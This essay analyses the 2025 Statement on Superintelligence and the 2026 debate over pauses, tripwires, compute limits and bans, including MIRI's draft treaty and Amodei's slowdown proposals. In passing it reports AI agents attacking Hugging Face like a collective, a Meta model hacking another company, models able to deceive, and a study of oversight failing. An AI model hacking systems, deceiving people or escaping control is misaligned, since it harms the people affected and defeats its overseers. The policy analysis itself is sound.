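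The organizers told TIME that they had chosen a more specific target because superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years. Tegmark gave a second reason in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate about the Statement. He said that many people he had met in Congress thought the only choice was between more AI and less, and he wanted them to see two paths, one toward tools that people can control and another toward machines that replace them. The 2023 letter had also asked for work on existing systems to continue, but its limit at GPT-4 would have stopped the next model of any kind. The new target addresses Yudkowsky's 2023 complaint in TIME that the letter was about "human-competitive" intelligence rather than AI smarter than people, but this alone does not show that the institute took the idea from him.

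The move from a pause to a prohibition is the change that most plausibly reflects a lesson learned. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* reported that he used the phrase again at the launch of the Statement. He said he sympathized with the companies' leaders because they were under irresistible pressure to keep going, and that campaigners therefore had to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the U.S. government stepped in. Aguirre similarly told TIME that only a widespread realization that people did not want superintelligence was likely to stop the companies.

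However, Tegmark had told The Guardian that he never expected the letter to stop the labs. If so, he learned little from their refusal, and the 2025 text mainly dropped a request he had not expected them to grant.

His model for stigma was human cloning, which the letter had cited as an example of restraint. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he argued that cloning people could have made someone a great deal of money, but that scientists and the public found it disgusting, and governments eventually banned it. He was responding to company heads who, he said, told him privately that superintelligence is inevitable and so dangerous that only they can build it safely. The comparison is weakened by the fact that no large industry had formed around human cloning when people rejected it, whereas by 2025 several of the richest companies in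 the world were working toward superintelligence.

The organizers told TIME that they had kept the text minimal to attract a wide range of signatories. Tegmark later called its vagueness "not a bug, but a feature", because he wanted to build political will before experts drafted the law. Hendrycks had given a similar reason for keeping the extinction statement short. The organizers may have been trying to repeat that statement's success, but it isn't part of either explanation.

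### Who signed, and who did not

"In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Tegmark told the Associated Press. Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Harari and Acemoglu had signed the 2023 letter and now signed the Statement. Hinton joined them, as did people who had never worked in technology:

- Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser
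- Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, conservative broadcasters
- Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim
- Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am

CBS News described Bannon and Beck as part of an attempt to appeal to President Trump's movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI development. Democratic Representative Don Beyer also signed.

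Supporters of the statement did not all want the same thing. Tegmark said in the debate that Mullen saw losing control of AI as a national security threat, whoever or whatever took over. People "from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders" feared that workers would come to depend on handouts from the government or from technology companies. Religious leaders worried about human dignity, and some disliked engineers building something like a god. Nate Soares, who had just published a book calling for a much more detailed ban, said he would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

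Most of the signatures came in the first week or so. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 at launch, and Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025) put the number above 1,000 on the same day. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 before the end of October, more than the 2023 letter had collected by August 2026. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 about a week after the launch. The institute's counter had reached 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō. An online count mostly shows how widely a campaign spread, so the breadth of the early list is better evidence of a change since 2023 than the total.

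Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 but did not sign this one. Harrison Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed* also listed Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, among those who had not signed. Demis Hassabis, the third head of a leading lab to sign in 2023, was not among the signatories the institute announced. Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but had not expected them to sign.

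They may still have believed in the danger when they refused to sign. They could endorse the 2023 extinction statement without changing any plans, but if Altman had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he would have been calling for a ban on what he had described as his company's purpose. Mowshowitz thought it would be more revealing to ask the 2023 signatories to reaffirm the extinction statement, because he believed many people's views on the subject had since become worse.

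One current OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, signed the statement. In 2023, nobody on the list of prominent signatories gave OpenAI as their employer. Aguirre expected others to follow Gao. "The beliefs are already there," he told TIME, but people did not feel free to state them.

### What the poll measured

The institute released a poll with the Statement. The polling firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

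Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

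The institute's headline figure was that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That combines the 30 percent who said never with about 34 percent who would allow development once safety and control were confirmed. Only the second group holds something like the Statement's position, and the answer they chose does not mention a legal ban, scientific consensus or public consent. Those who said never would presumably still prefer the Statement to no limit at all.

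The other headline figure was that 5 percent supported the status quo, meaning they wanted superhuman AI developed "as quickly as possible". About 11 percent more wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to what was happening. Bryson Gillette counted both groups, 16 percent in all, as "bought in" to continued development under current conditions. Tegmark's claim in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" therefore goes too far, because his 95 percent included people content with ordinary commercial development, people whose views the pollster classed as ambiguous, and people who were not sure.

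Support for regulation was broad but not always firm. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 percent of respondents backed slow, heavily regulated development and 12 percent opposed it. Respondents could support several approaches, however. Among those who worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52 percent supported unrestricted development, so some must have favored both.

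In the same poll, 64 percent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The institute had just replaced its call for a pause with a narrower demand, but its own poll gives no sign that the public found a pause less acceptable.

Whether people who knew more about AI were more cautious depended on how the pollster measured knowledge. Among those who scored well on a test of what AI can already do, 72 percent wanted superhuman AI to be developed only after it was proven safe, or never, compared with 49 percent of those who scored badly. But 46 percent of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development.

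The independent polls that the institute cited support its account of the public mood, but none included a question about whether governments should prohibit superintelligence. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Pew Research found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. YouGov found in March that 37 percent were concerned that AI could end the human race. The closest is the 2023 YouGov question about preventing superintelligence, and an advocacy group paid for that one too.

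### Old objections in a new setting

Reporters treated the Statement as a sequel to the 2023 letter. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* said the letter had made headlines without affecting the industry's pace, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) mentioned an earlier call "that Silicon Valley did not heed".

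Some objections to the earlier letter returned almost unchanged. Harrison Dupré wrote that some experts doubt superintelligence is achievable or think it is a long way off, and that existing AI was already spreading misinformation, producing nonconsensual pornography and sending users into mental health crises. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had made a similar complaint about the letter. This time the institute had a partial answer, because the statement's context paragraph mentions jobs, civil liberties and dignity alongside extinction. But a ban on superintelligence would not stop the sale of the existing products Harrison Dupré described.

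Mowshowitz replied to the "Stop AI" charge from Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, by noting that Krishnan did not expect even artificial general intelligence soon. He argued that anyone with that view should expect the ban to change almost nothing for years. His argument holds as long as lawmakers adopt the institute's strict definition. Under a looser one, the ban could cover ordinary commercial models much sooner.

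### Dean Ball and the problem of "until"

The fullest criticism came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He argued on X that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He said somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the whole world coordinated to prevent it, but that this coordination would create an organization with essentially unchecked power, which he thought worse.

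In 2023, Belrose and Barnett had made the second half of this argument against a long pause. It applies more strongly to the Statement than to a six-month halt, because a ban with no end date would need permanent enforcement. Mowshowitz answered that these were not the only two choices. Another participant pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without handing all power to one body.

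Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, defended vague declarations. He argued that people first have to learn that others share their concern, and can work out plans afterwards. He also asked why even the enforcement Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball conceded that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". The idea of waiting "until proven safe" worried him because he did not see how existing research could continue under it.

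Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had signed, was surprised. He had assumed the authors added the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz read the conditions the same way and doubted that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban.

Ball's objection to "until" was new, and he explained it more fully in the debate with Tegmark. He argued that speculation can't establish whether superintelligence is safe, so researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and study them under tight constraints. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that work, and it would become a monopoly or perhaps "a global governmental cartel". A flat "never" would create no such group. In 2023 Hubinger had told supporters of a pause to name the condition that would end it. The institute named two, and Ball objected that somebody would have to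 control the work needed to meet them.

Ball's argument is strongest at the last step before superintelligence, because evidence from weaker systems might not carry over to a much stronger one. Below that step, the Statement allows much more safety research than the letter would have, because researchers could study any model short of superintelligence, including models far more capable than GPT-4. Belrose's point that safety work needs stronger models is therefore much weaker against the Statement.

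A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter objected to the condition of public buy-in, asking whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the institute's two criteria. The reader wrote that new inventions usually cause a moral panic, so the conditions looked like an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. People accepted cars and telephones only after using them, but the Statement would require them to accept superintelligence before anyone built it.

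### Can a law ban something nobody can define?

Tegmark first answered the charge of vagueness by comparing the proposed ban to bans on child labor. People were right to demand those bans before anyone had defined "child" or "labor", he argued, and the definitions followed. Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. The 2023 letter had drawn similar complaints from Altman, who called it short on technical detail, and Mitchell, who asked what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The vagueness was a flaw in that letter, which asked for immediate action, but the organizers of the 2025 statement had chosen it.

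In the debate, Ball described a system that had solved the open problems in mathematics, sped up several sciences, and reasoned about law and wrote code better than any person. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. He warned that a statute broad enough to stop superintelligence might ban it, and could in practice amount to allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7.

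Tegmark said that a law need not define superintelligence. It could work like the rules for medicines, he said, under which a company must convince independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. He also cited nuclear reactors, saying that the law requires builders to calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before starting construction. For AI, he would have been content to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the U.S. government.

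Ball answered that aviation regulators check engines, blades and other parts against detailed standards, which engineers wrote from long experience, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. General-purpose AI had no such standards. He favored letting them develop through use, with lawsuits to deal with harm in the meantime, and controlling physical bottlenecks, such as companies that make DNA to order. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive".

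He accepted that lawsuits cannot deal with the largest disasters. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage would far exceed what any company could pay. Tegmark pressed the same point about extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

Ball also feared what a regulator would do with its power. He would not have worried about a law that asked the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not have supported it. Real regulators, he said, would hear from unions and established industries, and might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. He saw the Statement's broad support as evidence for this, since he suspected that many signatories had much vaguer worries than Tegmark's. Tegmark agreed that their reasons differed, but replied that whether to have safety standards was a separate question from what to put in them.

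### How likely is disaster, and what would China do?

Much of the disagreement was about probability. Ball put the chance that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark thought the chance of losing control was above 90 percent if governments imposed no binding rules. He relied partly on a paper he had written with three students. It examined a method in which people use AI systems to supervise stronger ones in stages, and found that control failed 92 percent of the time even in the most optimistic scenario. That result covers only one method and depends on the paper's assumptions, so it is better evidence for doubting that method than for an overall forecast above 90 percent.

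The two estimates also measure different things, since people could lose control of AI without dying in large numbers. The critique *What if superintelligence is just weak* traced Ball's low figure to the belief that superintelligence would not be especially powerful, and argued that an AI would only need to be better than people to defeat humanity, not all-powerful. Ball said in the debate that companies would probably not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government, but Tegmark doubted that they would be able to tell whether a model was likely to do so.

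On rivalry with China, the institute had argued in 2023 that nobody wins by launching an uncontrollable system. Tegmark now added that the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to prevent one. He said Musk had told him about warning senior Chinese officials, at a meeting in spring 2023, that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. China issued its first AI rules within a month, by Tegmark's account. The story is second-hand, and the timing does not prove that Musk's warning had any effect. Ball thought it would hurt the United States to slow down while others did not, but he feared tyranny most and believed that licensing AI would make it more likely.

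By the end of his debate with Ball, Tegmark had defended licenses and safety standards more than a prohibition. Such a system would still forbid an unsafe superintelligence, because no developer could get it approved. It would also apply to much weaker models, which the Statement does not cover. Ball said in his closing statement that Tegmark had spent little time defending his own published text.

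## Did the call for a ban replace pauses and tripwires?

The call for a ban did not replace the older proposals. In the year after the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, supporters of a ban produced a draft treaty and a bill in the U.S. Congress. Over the same period, employees and chief executives of AI companies asked for a slowdown, scientists asked for safeguards that depend on what a model can do, and some campaigners still asked for a pause. Several public figures supported two of these measures at once. Supporters of a ban also found that they needed thresholds when they tried to draft one.

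### How a ban becomes a limit on computation

Four researchers at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published their draft treaty a month after the Statement and presented it in 2026 at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the Statement's two conditions for lifting a prohibition and describes how one could work in practice.

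Nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists, and the MIRI researchers think people could not recover if the first one went wrong, so the rule has to apply earlier. The draft would stop progress before anyone builds AI systems that could automate AI research, because such systems might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. This forbids much more than the Statement does.

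The next problem is that nobody knows which training run would produce such a system. The researchers therefore regulate something that inspectors can measure, the number of calculations in the run:

- Above 10^24 operations, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would prohibit the run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the coalition would have to approve the run and monitor it.
- Below 10^22, anyone could train a model freely.

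The researchers set a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Under the agreement, people could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The strict limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 and a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposed in March 2025.

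Because algorithms keep improving, the MIRI researchers expect that models trained at the strict limit when the agreement takes effect will be more capable, perhaps much more, than models of that size today. They would therefore restrict research on better algorithms, as states already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, because algorithm research is much harder to detect than a chip cluster.

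To enforce the limits on training, police and intelligence agencies would locate existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would need about two years to reach the strict limit but only about a week to reach 10^22 operations. The rule would therefore hinder secret runs above the strict limit far more than unapproved runs in the middle band.

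Whoever monitors the middle band will also need a reason to refuse or stop a run. The natural reason is that the model shows a dangerous ability, and detecting one requires the tests that tripwires depend on.

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the parties could change the thresholds later. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, whereas the Statement also required strong public buy-in. The researchers accept that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian control. They also say the political will for the plan does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages.

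Sanders and Casar instead defined superintelligence by what a system can do. This avoids arguments about operations, but the definition is harder to make precise. The one-page summary of their bill covers systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. The press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, covers only those that exceed people across most domains. A model that only matches people could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

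Casar also said the bill would immediately halt particular abilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or replacing humans in building new AI. These resemble the abilities companies chose as tripwires.

### What people asked for in 2026

In March, a broad American coalition endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose stated aim is to keep humans in charge of AI. The endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the campaign group Pause AI, which are known for different kinds of halt. They also include the Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Like the Statement, the declaration drew support from both left and right, but this time organizations joined, and some of them have members they can mobilize.

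In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked governments to make a slowdown possible, because no company can stop alone, according to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had appealed to the labs first.

Two months later, Amodei (2026), a chief executive, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, linking to the employees' letter when he named his goal. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

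Amodei wanted companies to let outside evaluators work among their staff with employee-like access, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a global arrangement. He did not ask anyone to stop. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first measure. Some of the coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, an obstacle Alaga and Schuett had identified in competition law in 2023. Altman agreed with the goal and promised outside evaluators at OpenAI. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this endorsed no particular policy.

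In late September, Miotti urged governments in TIME to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. Six days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no formal means of enforcement and does not require anyone to halt.

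On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on containment. They said voluntary industry commitments were not enough. They wanted organizations to isolate models capable of cyberattacks from outside networks at first and put them under independent oversight, and an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. The rule for these models has the form of an if-then commitment, since a dangerous ability triggers a required safeguard. Hinton and Bengio had signed the Statement a year earlier, so they supported a ban on superintelligence and also asked for rules on weaker systems.

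More demands followed in November. Alexandr Wang, who had argued against a moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy* before he joined Meta, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded that Congress should both pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and governments to negotiate an agreement with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs a safety start-up, responded to a march in London by supporting a temporary global pause.

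On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law, and Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence. Two days later, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and again demanded both a pause and a ban, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

| Call in 2026 | What stops | What starts it | What ends it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Who must prove what |
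|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Nothing; progress slows | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | No date; an extra year or two would help | Frontier companies, first in democracies | Outside evaluators check; governments later | Companies: that they took time to make models safe |
| Miotti, September | Development of superintelligence | Government action now | At least 20 years in ControlAI's 2024 plan | Everyone | Governments | Those who want to build |
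| White House accord, September | Nothing | Signature | No halt to end | Six companies | Nobody formally | Companies, to an auditor |
| Scientists' letter, October | Outside connections of dangerous models, at first | A model's hacking ability | Not specified | Anyone developing or testing such models | Independent overseers, then an international body | Developers: that containment holds |
| Ansari, November | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | Action by Congress, before 2027 | Not specified | Developers under U.S. law | Congress, by law | Not specified |
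| Amodei, November | Training, internal use or release of an unsafe model | An audit, or abilities that outrun safeguards | Adequate safeguards | Companies at or near the frontier | A government authority | Developers: that safeguards match abilities |
| OpenAI, November | Progress past the next threshold | Scores on shared tests | Demonstrated safeguards | All frontier labs | Not specified | Developers: that safeguards suffice |

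No single type of proposal prevails in the table. Miotti asked for a prohibition, the scientists and OpenAI for tripwires, and Ansari for both a pause and a prohibition. Amodei proposed a slowdown without a halt in his September essay, while the law he proposed in November would give governments an enforceable tripwire.

### Self-improvement becomes the common target

Most of these people came to focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with less and less human involvement. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities and singled out recursive self-improvement. Casar said the bill targeted it, and Amodei wants a speed limit on it. MIRI's draft treaty is designed to stop progress before AI can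 automate research.

AI self-improvement is easier to regulate than superintelligence because it is already happening in part. A regulator can ask which models a company uses in its research today, but there is no superintelligence to examine. People who disagree about whether very powerful AI should be built can also act together to limit self-improvement. Amodei can support a limit while expecting to build very powerful AI, and Aguirre can support a stricter one while hoping that nobody does.

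Aguirre's demands also show how far the Future of Life Institute had moved toward ordinary regulation. Eleven months after the Statement, he called for companies to be required to get a license before developing a system and another before releasing it. He also wanted executives to face criminal liability if their systems cause significant harm, and countries to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. He did not explicitly repeat the call for a ban on superintelligence, but licensing before development would have a similar effect on any system whose maker could not show that it was controllable. Tegmark had defended this position in his debate with Dean Ball.

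OpenAI moved toward the Statement in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would be stricter than a safety test because they would remain even after researchers had solved alignment. But Altman and Brockman give no figure, name no enforcer and consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their limits would also rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

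The first of OpenAI's thresholds would depend on whether developers can monitor a model. The company wants to measure progress mainly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and it published its own record for comparison. Perplexity is a better measure than computation in that it reflects improved algorithms. But it is a weak guide to what a model can do after later training or with access to software, which may be why OpenAI also wants other tests. The proposal built on a 22 November essay in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared measures and on the monitoring they would need before each threshold (A News).

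### A slowdown with a calendar

In his case for more time, Amodei linked to the March 2023 letter and wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying them for alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. He called the 2026 models, which can do both, a gold mine for safety research. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable. Nora Belrose had opposed a pause in 2023 partly because safety researchers need strong models to study. Amodei accepted that premise and concluded that by 2026 it supported going slower.

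In November, Anthropic's CEO proposed that a company should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next one, and that a regulator could extend the wait (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). During the wait, the company could still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic's own trial of the idea lasts 14 days.

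To see what such a wait would do, suppose a company finishes a better model every 180 days and each new model doubles the speed of its research. METR found something close to this at Anthropic, whose models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

| Wait | Days at the old speed | Days at double speed | Research done, in old-speed days | Loss |
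|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 180 | 360 | none |
| 14 days | 14 | 166 | 346 | 4% |
| 60 days | 60 | 120 | 300 | 17% |
| 90 days | 90 | 90 | 270 | 25% |

Anthropic's rule would therefore slow it very little at this rate. A longer wait would matter more if self-improvement became much faster. With each model helping to build the next, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, even if it could otherwise finish one every month.

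Like the timed pause of 2023, this proposal has a stated length and leaves safety work alone. The wait would last two to three months instead of the letter's six, but it would recur with every major model. It would also restrict much less, because a company could keep training with its older models and selling everything it has. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining is closer to the letter because it postpones a training run, but it applies to one company, which chose the date.

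Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see when pretraining begins. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable", and this one was public but not verifiable. The post also noted that the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, included a postponement of more than a month among the risks to investors. That is fairly good evidence that the delay was real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. It also shows that the delay was a month old when Amodei presented it as a safety measure.

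Outside evaluators could answer the objection if they could see everything, but Mowshowitz doubts that they can. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he called the commitment to employee-like access excellent but reported that the labs had not given all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also questioned Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause. Amodei worries that authoritarian states might get ahead, but that worry does not apply to a halt that binds everyone. Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined, because a no would mean that China was not his main objection.

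Amodei's proposed law is much stronger than his company's promises. Government agencies, or auditors they approve, would test models. Under a clear procedure, an authority could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk or whose safeguards did not match its abilities. Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause when safeguards fell behind. Amodei now wanted the state to hold every developer to a similar rule, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone.

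Supporters of a ban thought this fell short. Sanders introduced his bill 11 days after Amodei's first essay. In the press release reprinted by Orlando Advocate, he compared AI development to a car speeding toward a cliff and said the driver must brake, not just ease off the gas. He named nobody, but the remark fits the slowdown better than any other proposal of that month. After the second essay, safety experts warned that Amodei's law would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), and Casar repeated that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned.

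### Those who want neither a ban nor a slowdown

Trump rejected both. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, in remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He said he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But he seems to have meant AI in general, because in the same speech he announced that the government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents. That makes the quotation weaker evidence that he rejected both. The White House accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title for the same reason and does not concern the kind of system the Statement would prohibit.

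China's reaction was also hostile. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's position gave some basis for that description, since he wanted any slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, and he supported tighter limits on chip exports to China (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). It is much harder to persuade a country to accept an agreement designed to keep its rival ahead. MIRI's draft treaty accepts the loss of the American lead, which makes it more attractive to China and less attractive to Washington.

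Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His position is that companies can decide case by case. But that approach did not prevent a failure at Meta, which had disclosed that one of its models hacked another company after a testing mistake.

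Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He has argued that the year's incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. This is a serious objection to a ban, because poor isolation of a test environment is little evidence of whether superintelligence would be controllable. It is a much weaker objection to the letter, whose main request was for better containment, an engineering remedy.

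The complaint that future dangers distract from present ones also returned. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the danger came from "technofascists". Her argument closely follows the one Bender, Gebru and their co-authors made against the 2023 letter.

Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections nonetheless made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The result helps Amodei's proposal more than the ban, since Trump can still veto a bill and many Democrats who want regulation have not endorsed a ban. Sanders wants the new majority to pass a data-center moratorium, a pause and a ban together.

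### Which calls answered earlier ones

The citations in these texts do not show a progression from pause to tripwire to ban. The MIRI researchers cite the Statement as something to implement, while Amodei cites the 2023 letter to say that it came too early. Sanders's office points to companies' broken promises to halt, and the October scientists say that voluntary measures are inadequate. These last two are the clearest cases in which disappointment with company commitments led to stronger demands, for a ban in one case and mandatory containment in the other.

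Team Human, a campaign by popular video creators, combines nearly all of these strands. Its one demand is to slow AI down through international agreements, and it links to the Statement, the 2023 sentence on extinction and the employees' letter in support. It wants governments to track chips as they track nuclear material. It also cites a September poll in which 68 percent backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Because that figure covers both, it doesn't show which one people prefer. The Center for AI Safety, which kept policy out of its extinction statement in 2023, will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

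People inside the companies are also divided. Besides the 1,300 who asked for a slowdown, several current employees endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind (Los Angeles Times).

In 2023 campaigners asked for a pause of at least six months, and the companies ignored them. In 2026 the campaigners and legislators who asked for a pause mostly didn't specify its length or, like Sanders and Casar, tied its end to new federal rules. The proposals that specified a number of days or weeks came from Anthropic, which intended to resume training and so had the most practical use for a date.
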